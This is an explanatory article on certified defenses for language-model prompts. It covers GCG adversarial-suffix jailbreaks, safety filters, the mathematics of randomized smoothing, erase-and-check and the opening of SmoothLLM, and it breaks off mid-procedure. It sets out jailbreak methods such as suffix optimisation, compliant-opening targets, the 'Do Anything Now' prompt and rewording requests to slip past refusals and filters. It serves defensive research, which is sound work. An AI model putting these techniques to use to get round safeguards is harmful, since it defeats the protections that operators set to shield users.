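# Randomized Smoothing and Certified Defenses for Language Model Prompts

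## Jailbreaks, safety filters and what it means to certify a defense

A certified defense for language model prompts is a procedure that decides how to treat a user's prompt and comes with a proof that attackers of a specified kind cannot change the decision. Most of these procedures make many altered copies of the prompt, run a model on each copy and combine the results. The mathematics behind the proofs comes from image recognition, where a technique called randomized smoothing made it possible around 2019 to prove things about the behavior of large neural networks. Work on prompts began in 2023, after automated attacks started getting chatbots to write things their developers had trained them to withhold.

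### Refusals and jailbreaks

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In a chatbot, the user controls only their own message, which sits inside a longer input that also contains the developer's instructions and markers that separate the speakers.

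Language models learn from web text, some of which explains how to build weapons or commit fraud. Developers therefore use human feedback to train the models further to refuse requests for such material. This training makes an apology the most likely response to a request for bomb instructions, but the model is still capable of producing the instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse.

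People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), whose *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* introduced one of the two founding defenses for prompts, describe the "Do Anything Now" prompt and the simpler trick of asking the model to begin its reply with "Absolutely! Here's". Such prompts took ingenuity to write and often stopped working. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an optimizer to generate jailbreaks instead. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix, a string (often gibberish) that makes the model comply.

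The search for a suffix needs a number to improve, and Zou and colleagues chose the probability of a compliant opening. If x is the whole input and t is a sentence such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb", GCG minimizes

L(x) = −log p(t | x),

the negative log-probability that the answer begins with t. A model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on. The target sentence repeats the request for a reason: with "Sure" alone as the target, the search could settle on a suffix like "Nevermind, tell me a joke", which gets a cheerful and harmless answer.

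GCG then improves the suffix one token at a time. The attacker needs access to the model's internals because each step starts from the gradient of L, which gives a rough estimate of how much every possible token swap at every position in the suffix would lower L. The algorithm keeps the 256 most promising substitutes for each position, draws 512 swaps at random from that pool, runs the model on each of the 512 candidates and keeps the best one. Zou and colleagues ran 500 such steps on suffixes of 20 tokens, or 256,000 candidates per suffix. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) give the same figure for the attack in *SMOOTHLLM*, which introduced the other founding defense.

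With a fresh suffix for each request, GCG broke the open model Vicuna-7B on 99 of 100 harmful requests and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on 56. A single suffix, optimized on 25 requests at once, worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna and 84% of those to Llama 2. Suffixes optimized on open models also worked on commercial models whose internals Zou and colleagues could not see. At least one of their suffixes succeeded for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. When Robey and colleagues repeated part of the experiment about two months later, suffixes from Vicuna broke GPT-4 on 5.6% of requests, down from 34.5% in the original. They attributed the drop to patches by OpenAI.

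### Judges, success rates and filters

Every percentage above depends on somebody or something deciding whether an answer counts as a jailbreak. That rule or model is the judge. Robey and colleagues write it as a function JB that takes an answer and returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. For n harmful requests G₁, …, Gₙ with suffixes S₁, …, Sₙ, the attack success rate is

ASR = (1/n) · Σⱼ JB(LLM([Gⱼ; Sⱼ])),

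the share of requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer, as scored by that judge.

The simplest way to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded is to search the answer for phrases from a list. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of about thirty strings, among them "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "illegal". This method can err in both directions. If a model gives the instructions and adds that they are illegal, the answer counts as a refusal. Robey and colleagues found the opposite error when they scrambled prompts heavily. Llama 2 replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and the reply was scored as a jailbreak because it contained no apology. Human readers, trained classifiers or a second language model can also judge the answers.

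Success rates also depend on the counting rule and the choice of requests. The 86.6% for GPT-3.5 includes every request that at least one of several suffixes broke, while the best single short suffix reached 47.4%. Most of the early work used AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues assembled. Robey and colleagues counted 24 requests on almost exactly the same topic, bomb-making, among its 520 harmful behaviors. Two success rates are comparable only if they were measured with the same judge, counting rule and requests.

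An operator can add a safety filter instead of relying on the model's own refusals. The filter is a classifier that labels each prompt harmful or safe before the model answers. Kumar and colleagues built one by instructing Llama 2 to reply "harmful" or "not harmful", and another by training DistilBERT, a small, fast text classifier, on harmful and safe prompts. A filter is easier to reason about than a chatbot because it has only two possible outputs, but it is no harder to fool. Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack their DistilBERT filter, and with 20 added tokens the filter labeled every harmful prompt safe.

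### Why a record of failed attacks was not enough

An empirical defense rests on its test results: the designers tried certain attacks and few got through. A certified defense rests on a proof, and a proof needs a threat model, the exact set of changes that the attacker is able to make. For images the usual choice is the set of all perturbations below a certain size. For adversarial suffixes, Kumar and colleagues write the set as

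SuffixTM(P, l) = { P + α : |α| ≤ l },

that is, the prompt P followed by any sequence α of at most l tokens. No one can test this set member by member. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens there are about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ suffixes of length 20. A certificate is a proof that the defense's decision holds for every one of them, including those that no existing attack would find.

Proofs are appealing in large part because of a decade of failed defenses in computer vision. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misidentify an object, and most of the defenses proposed against such adversarial examples did not last. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods in early work, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) then examined nine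 defenses from a single year of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that were claimed to be robust even against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the nine owed their apparent strength to missing, wrong or noisy gradients, which stop an attack that follows gradients but leave the damaging images for a better attack to find. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, staying within the threat model stated in each paper.

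Some of those seven defenses altered the image at random before classifying it, which is close to what smoothing does. The randomness made any single gradient unreliable, so Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and followed the average. Random alteration therefore gives no security merely by confusing the attacker, and any security smoothing has must come from something else.

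Defenses kept failing even after testing improved. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defenses whose designers had tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense, rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Using existing techniques, they then attacked thirteen recent defenses, almost all of them tested in this way, and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below what its designers had reported. In many cases the designers had reused an adaptive attack built against an earlier defense without adjusting it to their own.

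Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that none does. No number of failed attacks can show that. Defenses for prompts ran into this problem early, when attacks that write fluent suffixes got past filters that flag gibberish. Kumar and colleagues give this history as their reason for wanting a certificate.

A certificate covers only attacks within its threat model. Most methods are also conservative and may fail to certify an input even though no successful attack on it exists, so a missing certificate does not show that the input is vulnerable. The usual summary is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the right decision provably holds under any attack within the threat model. Accuracy under a real attack within that model is always at least as high.

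### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the technique its standard form. Earlier papers had proved weaker guarantees for the same construction. It starts from any classifier f, the base classifier. To classify an image x, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, run f on the noisy image, and repeat with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often:

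g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Suppose there are two classes, and f assigns noisy copies of x to class A with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then g returns A for x and also for every x + δ whose perturbation δ has Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. It is zero at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. With more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is a lower bound on the leading class's probability and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's.

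The idea of the proof is fairly simple. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and an attacker who moves the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old cloud and the new one mostly overlap, so a class that held a large majority in the old cloud cannot lose the new one. To find the exact limit, Cohen and colleagues assume the worst about f. All they know is that class A covers a share p of the old cloud. Which arrangement of A's territory would hurt most when the cloud moves? By an argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on optimal statistical tests, it is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the side that the cloud is leaving. That boundary lies a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. After the move, A keeps a share of

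Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

and this stays above one half for as long as ‖δ‖ is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier with the same p does at least as well.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is about 0.64, since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. A perturbation of length 0.4 can cut A's share from 90% to 68% at worst, so A still wins. At length 0.64 the worst case is an even split. At 0.7 A's share can fall to 45%, so the attack would succeed against some classifier with these vote shares, though perhaps not against the one in use. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of length 1.0 can change a thousand pixels by 8 steps each on the usual 255-step scale, so one of length 0.64 can change them by about 5 steps each.

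The theorem assumes nothing about f, including the network's size or design, because the proof uses only the share of the vote. Smoothing could therefore certify networks that other proof methods could not handle, and in 2019 it was the only certified defense shown to work on full-size images from ImageNet, the standard large collection of labeled photographs. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

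The guarantee reduces accuracy, even when f has been trained on noisy images. More noise gives larger radii but destroys more of the image. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, and the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images without an attack. For radius 3.0, their best choice was σ = 1.0, which gave 12% certified accuracy and 44% ordinary accuracy.

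### Estimating the vote

No one can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their certification procedure classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class, then classifies 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many fall in that class. From this count it computes a lower bound on the true share, with 99.9% confidence, and uses the bound as p in the formula. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and its radius. Otherwise, it abstains. The resulting guarantee has a small, known chance of error (0.1% in their experiments), which comes only from the sampling.

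The p = 0.9 in the worked example is therefore a bound, not a raw count. With 1,000 copies, about 93% would have to agree to support a bound of 0.9 at 99.9% confidence. Small samples give weak bounds. Even if all n copies fall in the same class, the bound is only 0.001^(1/n), which for σ = 0.5 works out as follows.

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Certified radius (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
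| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Ten unanimous votes certify a radius close to zero. From a hundred votes on, the radius grows slowly, and Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes around 100,000 samples.

Prediction without a radius takes less computation than certification because it needs only enough votes to tell the winner from the runner-up. The prediction procedure returns the leading class if its lead is statistically clear and abstains otherwise. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, while certifying one image took 110 seconds. An attacker who cannot flip the majority may still be able to make the system abstain often by pushing the vote close to even.

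Smoothing succeeded where the empirical defenses had failed, but it was hardly used outside research. Zou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that practitioners almost never use the best defenses from computer vision, including smoothing, because they are slow, lower ordinary accuracy and usually cover only a narrow set of attacks. Three years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* was no more favorable, noting that the certified radii are typically smaller than changes a person would fail to notice and that smoothing still requires substantial computation.

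### What changes when the input is a prompt

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent in text, because a word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Even swapping a single character can alter how the model splits the whole string into tokens. A defense for prompts has to delete, replace or rephrase text, and the theorem above does not cover any of these operations. Smoothing does not require Gaussian noise, as *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains in general terms, and other theorems exist for discrete changes. But each kind of alteration needs its own proof, and the guarantee is measured in a different unit, such as a number of tokens.

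A chat model also produces no label to count. Its answers vary in length, and a thousand altered prompts may yield a thousand different answers, with no majority among them. The defense can instead classify the prompt with a safety filter and leave the chatbot's answers out of the proof, or it can use a judge to label each answer 0 or 1. Either way, the guarantee applies to the output of the filter or the judge. If the judge mistakes puzzled replies for jailbreaks, as the phrase list did, the proof does not establish whether the model was jailbroken, and more samples will not fix that.

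The hardest difference to handle between image attacks and jailbreaks is the attacker's freedom. An image attack matters because the altered picture still looks right to a person, so a bound on the size of the change is a reasonable threat model. A jailbreaker writes the entire prompt and only has to deceive the model. As Kumar and colleagues point out, there is no reason to keep the changes small or hidden, and GCG does not. The harmful requests in AdvBench average 16 tokens, so a 20-token suffix is longer than the average request. A certificate for prompts must therefore allow for changes as large as the input itself.

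The attacker can also reword the request. Where their suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, Zou and colleagues gave one team member thirty seconds per request to reword it by hand, with changes as slight as replacing "Generate instructions" with "Create a tutorial". Nearly all of the remaining attacks then succeeded, using prompts outside SuffixTM(P, l) for the original P at any length l.

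## Erase-and-check: removing tokens and filtering what remains

A suffix attack leaves the harmful request P intact, so a defender who knew where P ended could cut off the rest and run a safety filter on P alone. Because the defender doesn't know where P ends, Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check procedure tries every possible cut up to a fixed limit and runs the filter on what remains each time. They released the procedure in 2023 and published it at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024.

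### The procedure and its guarantee

The operator first chooses the erase length d, the maximum number of tokens the procedure will remove. Eᵢ denotes the prompt without its last i tokens. The procedure has three steps.

1. Run the safety filter on the whole prompt. If the filter labels it harmful, label the prompt harmful and stop.
2. For i = 1, 2, …, d, run the filter on Eᵢ. If the filter labels Eᵢ harmful, label the prompt harmful and stop.
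3. If no check has raised a flag, label the prompt safe.

Erase-and-check labels a prompt harmful if the filter flags any of the sequences it checks. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a request for instructions on making an explosive device, followed by the six-token suffix "hilt thou ordinary the our tly". With d = 10, erasing one to five tokens leaves part of the suffix, and erasing seven to ten also removes part of the request. The proof relies only on the check that erases six tokens, which leaves exactly the original request.

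Theorem 1 states the guarantee. Let the filter and the procedure return 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, and let H be any distribution or dataset of harmful prompts. Then, for every suffix α of at most d tokens,

E[ erase-and-check(P + α) ] ≥ E[ filter(P) ], with P drawn from H.

To prove the theorem, suppose the procedure receives the prompt P + α. Removing the last |α| tokens leaves P, and since |α| is at most d, the procedure checks P. (If α is empty, this is the check in step 1.) So whenever the filter flags P, the procedure flags P + α, at that check or an earlier one. If the filter is random and flags P with probability p, the procedure flags P + α with probability at least p, because the other checks can only raise this probability. Averaging over H completes the proof.

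The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker found α, so computing the certified accuracy doesn't require running an attack. The certified accuracy against every suffix of up to d tokens is the rate at which the filter catches clean harmful requests, and it is the same whether d is 5 or 500. The procedure also draws no random copies, so it never abstains and has none of the sampling error that Cohen and colleagues had to allow for.

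The guarantee holds only if the attacked prompt has the form P + α, where P is a request that the filter recognizes. It does not cover a suffix of d + 1 tokens, although the filter may well flag a request followed by one leftover token. It also does not cover fluent jailbreaks of any length that have no separable suffix. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran a hundred such prompts against six open models in *Breaking the Assumptions*, and erase-and-check lowered the average attack success rate only from 13.33% to 13.16%.

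The guarantee also has a small gap, because the theorem counts tokens, while a deployed system usually receives text and splits it into tokens. If the first characters of the suffix merge into a token with the end of the request, erasing tokens can't recover P exactly. The result would usually be close enough to P for the filter to flag it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Inserted blocks and scattered tokens

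Attackers need not put their tokens at the end. Kumar and colleagues define two wider threat models. In insertion mode, the attacker places one unbroken block anywhere in the request:

InsertionTM(P, l) = { P₁ + α + P₂ : P₁ + P₂ = P and |α| ≤ l }.

In infusion mode, the attacker can add up to l tokens anywhere in the prompt, together or apart. Insertion is a special case of infusion, and the suffix attack is a special case of insertion. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that scattered its tokens, but they included this mode to show that the method could cover attacks that had not yet been developed.

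Only the erasing step changes. For insertions, the procedure removes every contiguous block of up to d tokens, and for infusions, every subset of up to d tokens. The proof still holds because one of these blocks or subsets is exactly the set of tokens the attacker added, and removing it leaves P.

The number of passes changes a great deal. An average AdvBench request with a 20-token GCG suffix is 36 tokens long. With d = 20, a prompt of n tokens requires one pass on the whole prompt plus one for each erased version.

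| Where the added tokens may be | Filter passes | n = 36 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 1 + d | 21 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1 + Σⱼ (n − j + 1), for j = 1 to d | 531 | 3,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | Σⱼ C(n, j), for j = 0 to d | about 55 billion | about 1.8 × 10²⁷ |

In suffix mode, the number of passes depends only on d, not on the prompt length n. For one block, it grows roughly as nd. Kumar and colleagues also describe a version that guards against k separate blocks, where the number grows roughly as (nd)^k. For scattered tokens, the number is impractically large when d is the length of a GCG suffix.

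These counts also apply to safe prompts that are accepted, because the procedure runs every check before accepting a prompt. It stops at the first flag, so it may reject a harmful prompt after a single check.

### How false alarms add up

Theorem 1 gives no guarantee for safe prompts. Kumar and colleagues see no reason for a user to make a safe prompt look harmful, so they only measure the procedure's accuracy on unattacked safe prompts. This is reasonable when the user writes the whole prompt, but less so when the prompt includes somebody else's text, such as a web page, because a stranger could plant a harmful sentence there and get the whole prompt rejected.

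Even without an attacker, each check is one more chance to flag a safe prompt by mistake. If the filter wrongly flags a share e of safe texts, and its errors on different texts are independent, then m checks produce at least one false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − e)ᵐ.

A filter that errs on 0.1% of safe texts looks excellent. After 531 checks it flags about 41% of safe prompts.

| Error on a single safe text | 21 checks | 531 checks | 3,811 checks |
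|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 41% | 98% |
| 1% | 19% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

Recently measured false-alarm rates for filters fall near the bottom of this table. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.83%) when it checked each prompt once. At that rate, 21 independent checks would flag about a third of safe prompts. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 5.4% for Llama Guard on prompts.

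A filter's errors on the erased versions of a prompt are not independent, because those versions share most of their words. If a filter with a 0.1% error rate made all its mistakes on the same few prompts, those prompts would fail every check, and the rate after 531 checks would still be 0.1%. If no two mistakes fell on the same prompt, the rate would reach 531 × 0.1%, or about 53%. The actual rate for a given filter lies between these two and must be measured.

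Erase-and-check can flag harmless prompts even when its filter makes no errors. For example, the harmless question "How do I build a bomb shelter?" becomes a request for a bomb when its ending is erased, and a good filter flags that request. No procedure could avoid this false alarm and keep the guarantee, because the threat model includes any harmful request followed by a short suffix, and the question fits that description. Such false alarms become more common as the erase length increases or the threat model widens. In infusion mode, erase-and-check flags a harmless prompt if deleting some d words from anywhere in it leaves something harmful.

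To reduce false alarms on prompt fragments, Kumar and colleagues instructed the Llama 2 filter to answer "not harmful" when a request was unclear, or too short and incomplete. They trained the DistilBERT filter on 400 harmful prompts, 400 safe ones, and erased versions of the safe prompts, also labeled safe. To match the threat model, they erased endings for suffix mode, blocks for insertion mode, and subsets of up to three tokens for infusion mode. They did not add erased versions of the harmful prompts, since part of a harmful request need not be harmful. This left far more safe examples than harmful ones, so they repeated the harmful prompts and weighted the two classes differently.

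### Results on harmful and safe prompts

The Llama 2 filter detected 92% of the 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench. Because its replies vary from run to run, Kumar and colleagues estimated this figure from 60,000 samples, which puts it within one percentage point at 99.9% confidence. The DistilBERT filter detected all 120 AdvBench prompts that they had held out from training. By Theorem 1, these rates, 92% and 100%, are the certified accuracies under all three threat models, since the proof depends only on how the filter classifies the clean request.

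The choice of d and threat model affects only the results for safe prompts. In suffix mode with d = 20, erase-and-check passed 97% of 520 safe prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% of 120 with DistilBERT. In insertion mode, the Llama 2 version lost accuracy faster as d increased, as expected given the larger number of checks. Kumar and colleagues stopped at d = 12 because accuracy and speed had both fallen too far. The DistilBERT version still passed 118 of 120 safe prompts (98.3%) in insertion mode at d = 10, 20 and 30.

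In infusion mode, where adversarial tokens can be scattered through the prompt, the experiments went up to only d = 3 erased tokens with Llama 2 and d = 6 with DistilBERT. The DistilBERT version labeled every safe prompt as safe at d = 2 and d = 4, and all but one at d = 6. The 100% certificate therefore holds here, but only for up to six added tokens, less than a third the length of a GCG suffix.

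Training on fragments seems to have worked very well on these prompts. A safe prompt of 14 tokens, about the average under DistilBERT's tokenizer, has around 6,500 versions with up to six tokens missing. If the filter had a 0.1% chance, independently, of wrongly flagging each version as harmful, nearly every safe prompt would have failed, but only one in 120 did. The filter's error rate per check on these fragments must have been far below 0.1%, or its errors must have been heavily concentrated in a few prompts.

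But the prompts were short, which makes the insertion results in particular look better than they would on longer prompts. No safe prompt had more than 30 tokens under DistilBERT's tokenizer, and the average was 14. At that length, raising d from 10 to 30 adds only about ten checks to the 96 needed at d = 10, because there are only 14 tokens to erase. That is probably why accuracy did not change between d = 10 and d = 30. A 200-token prompt would trigger thousands of checks on kinds of fragments the filter had never been given, and the experiment included no prompt that long.

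### An easy test set

How informative a certified accuracy is depends on the set of harmful requests used to measure it, which for DistilBERT has 120 prompts. Under the same kind of bound that Cohen and colleagues applied to votes, 120 successes in 120 trials give a lower bound of 94.4% on the true rate at 99.9% confidence. This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the requests an operator would face.

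AdvBench is a poor approximation of such draws. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that more than 45% of its prompts were near-identical to another prompt at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were almost exact copies at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Kumar and colleagues split AdvBench into 400 prompts for training and validating the classifier and 120 for testing, so many of the test prompts probably had a close relative in the training data.

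The wording also makes the task easier. Golchin and Wetter point out that AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, often use phrases such as "without getting caught" and "commit identity theft", which people with bad intentions rarely write. ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts when asked for lists of safe and useful ones, and they cover subjects like Halloween folklore and the life of Marie Curie. A classifier could separate the two sets by vocabulary alone. Neither set seems designed to include hard cases such as the bomb shelter.

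Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, tested erase-and-check on more realistic questions, which people had asked chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing them. They concluded that it handled malicious prompts well but rejected too many harmless ones to be practical. However, they were presenting a competing detector, and their filter was the protected chatbot itself (Llama 2 or Vicuna) instead of a classifier trained on fragments. Their criticism therefore applies more to the Llama 2 version of erase-and-check than to the DistilBERT version, for which they report no comparable test.

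Theorem 1 still holds for any H, and an operator can measure a filter on harder requests to get a meaningful number. But the 100% figure applies only to AdvBench, and a filter's accuracy on subtler requests could be much lower.

### Why one flag certifies more than a majority

Erase-and-check could have taken a majority vote, as randomized smoothing does. To compare the two rules, Kumar and colleagues define a voting version that checks the same d + 1 texts but labels the prompt harmful only if the filter flags more than half of them. Their Theorem 2 puts an upper limit on the suffix length that this version can certify for a request P:

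longest certifiable suffix ≤ min( s − 1, ⌊d/2⌋ ),

where s is the number of texts that the filter flags when it checks P with no suffix attached.

The majority vote certifies only d/2 tokens because attacker tokens can remain in too many of the texts it counts. With d = 20 there are 21 texts. If the suffix has 10 tokens, 10 of the texts contain some or all of it, and in the worst case the filter labels all of them safe. The other 11 are the request and ten shortened versions of it, which are just enough for a majority if the filter labels them all harmful. With an 11-token suffix, only 10 texts are free of attacker tokens, and the vote can go the wrong way. Erase-and-check certifies 20 tokens with the same 21 checks.

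Half of d overstates the length the voting version can certify, because the vote also needs the filter to flag shortened requests. "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" is harmless without its last word. If the filter flags only the complete sentence, s is 1 and the certifiable length is zero. The vote would pass this request even with no suffix, by 20 to 1. Kumar and colleagues computed the limit for 50 AdvBench prompts at several values of d, and it fell well below the certified accuracy of erase-and-check at every suffix length of practical interest.

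Image classifiers can't use the one-flag rule because they have to protect every class. If a single vote were enough for the label "dog", an attacker could get any image labeled "dog" by changing one copy. Jailbreakers only want harmful prompts to be labeled safe, so a single flag can be enough to label a prompt harmful. But each copy checked adds another chance of a false alarm. A majority vote mostly avoids this problem because a few wrong flags among 21 are outvoted.

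### Three shortcuts without a certificate

Kumar and colleagues also propose three faster procedures that skip most of the exhaustive search. They tested all three on harmful prompts with GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens, using DistilBERT as the filter. They had optimized the suffixes against the filter alone.

RandEC checks the whole prompt and a random sample of the erased versions. With d = 20 and a 30% sample, it makes seven passes instead of 21, and it detected more than 90% of the attacked prompts. Since it checks fewer texts, it raises no more false alarms than the full procedure.

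RandEC still has a weak guarantee, although Kumar and colleagues don't claim one. A random 30% sample includes the exact cut that restores the original request 30% of the time, so if the filter always catches the clean request, RandEC detects at least 30% of attacks of any design. The rest of its 90% detection rate depends on the attack. In most of the successful detections, the filter must have flagged a text that still contained part of the suffix or had lost part of the request, which suggests that GCG suffixes tend to stop working when cut short. An attacker could try to build a suffix that still works after being shortened.

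In each round, GreedyEC tries deleting each token in turn and keeps the deletion that most raises the filter's harmful score. It labels the prompt harmful as soon as the harmful score exceeds the safe one. After nine rounds it detected over 94% of attacked prompts and mislabeled fewer than 4% of safe ones. Its main advantage is that it needs no assumption about where the attacker put the tokens. Nine rounds on a 36-token prompt take about 290 passes, roughly half of what the full procedure needs for an inserted block and far fewer than the billions it needs for scattered tokens. For a plain suffix, however, the full procedure needs only 21 passes and provides a proof.

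GradEC uses gradient descent to search for tokens to erase. It assigns each token a weight between 0 and 1, scales the token's internal representation by that weight, and adjusts the weights to make the filter more likely to label the text harmful. At every step it rounds the weights to 0 or 1, erases the tokens with weight 0 and runs the filter on the remaining text. GradEC needs access to the filter's gradients, so it can't use a filter behind a commercial interface. After 100 steps it detected 76% of the attacked prompts, the lowest rate of the three.

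RandEC approaches the certified procedure as it is given more computation, but GreedyEC and GradEC do not. The latter two use the filter's scores to choose which tokens to erase, so an attacker who can make the filter misclassify the whole prompt may also be able to make these methods erase the wrong tokens.

### Fewer checks since 2024

Kumar and colleagues suggested reducing the number of filter passes as future work. As of October 2026, no published successor appears to have done this while keeping the certificate. It is likely to be hard for any defense that offers the guarantee of Theorem 1 for an arbitrary filter. Any of the d + 1 texts obtained by cutting a prompt Q could be the attacker's original request, so the defense has to label Q harmful if the filter flags even one of them. With nothing known about the filter, the defense has to run it on all of them before it can label Q safe.

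Reducing the computation therefore requires exploiting how the filter works. For example, a classifier that reads strictly left to right could in principle classify every prefix of the prompt in one pass, which is all that suffix mode needs. This doesn't work for DistilBERT, which reads in both directions, and even a left-to-right classifier would need separate passes to check for inserted blocks.

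The more recent proposals give up the proof instead. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) presents a pipeline that removes suffixes before the prompt reaches the model. It cites two limitations of erase-and-check as motivation: the method needs many passes, and it covers only attacks of bounded length. It describes the number of passes as exponential, which is true for scattered tokens, but for the suffixes that the pipeline targets, each additional token erased adds only one pass.

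Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, try to find where the suffix begins, which would make most of erase-and-check's cuts unnecessary. Their detector tracks the model's uncertainty about each next token and raises an alarm when the uncertainty stays above its usual level. In tests on 1,012 attacked prompts from five attack methods, 79.6% of its alarms fell inside the suffix. Placed in front of Llama Guard, it reduced the number of Llama Guard calls by 17 to 22% when most traffic was harmless, without reducing detection quality. However, an alarm inside the suffix does not give the exact boundary, and a suffix that leaves the uncertainty unchanged would raise no alarm.

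Two other papers go back to smoothing and keep a certificate, but change what it covers. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes tokens at random and certifies robustness to a number of text edits, counting insertions, deletions and substitutions. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) certifies that a model keeps refusing within a given number of token edits.

A faster procedure would still inherit the filter's mistakes on clean requests, and proving things about the filter is hard too. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins and Ekka (2026) tried to do this for three toxic-text classifiers they had trained, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They drew a box around the internal representations of known harmful prompts and calculated whether the classifier would label every point in the box harmful. For each classifier, every box they tried contained points it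 would label safe, even though the classifiers scored well in ordinary testing. These points may not match any prompt a person could type, so they are not yet attacks.

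## SmoothLLM: several altered copies, several answers, one vote

Unlike erase-and-check, which needs a separate filter to recognize harmful requests, SmoothLLM relies on the chatbot's own refusals. It sends several slightly damaged copies of a prompt to the chatbot, counts how many answers are jailbreaks and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania released the method in October 2023 and published a revised version in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2025.

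### Fragile suffixes

SmoothLLM is based on the observation that small changes easily disrupt GCG suffixes. Robey and colleagues generated suffixes for Vicuna and Llama 2, randomly changed a small share of the characters in each one and tried the attacks again. At nearly every level of change, the attack success rate fell by at least half. With 10% of the characters changed, it fell below 1% for some kinds of change. These were inserted characters and overwritten blocks according to the paper's text, but scattered replacements according to the figure's caption.

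The suffix is probably fragile because GCG tunes an exact sequence of tokens, and changing one character can alter that sequence. The request itself is ordinary English, which a model can usually understand despite a few typos. Once the suffix stops working, the model processes a misspelled request for a bomb and refuses it.

### The procedure

As with erase-and-check, the defender doesn't know where the suffix begins, so SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt. The operator chooses the perturbation rate q and the number of copies N. In a prompt of m characters, each copy gets M = ⌊qm⌋ random changes of one of three kinds:

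- **Insert:** pick M characters at random and add a random character after each.
- **Swap:** pick M positions at random and replace the character at each with a random one.
- **Patch:** pick a block of M consecutive characters and replace all of them.

The new characters come from an alphabet of 100 printable characters. The attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. At q = 10%, a swap changes 16 characters, on average about nine in the suffix and seven in the request.

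The procedure then has four steps.

1. Make N altered copies Q₁, …, Q_N, each with fresh random changes.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Have the judge label each answer 1 (jailbreak) or 0, and set V = 1 if the average label is above a margin γ, otherwise V = 0. The standard margin is 1/2.
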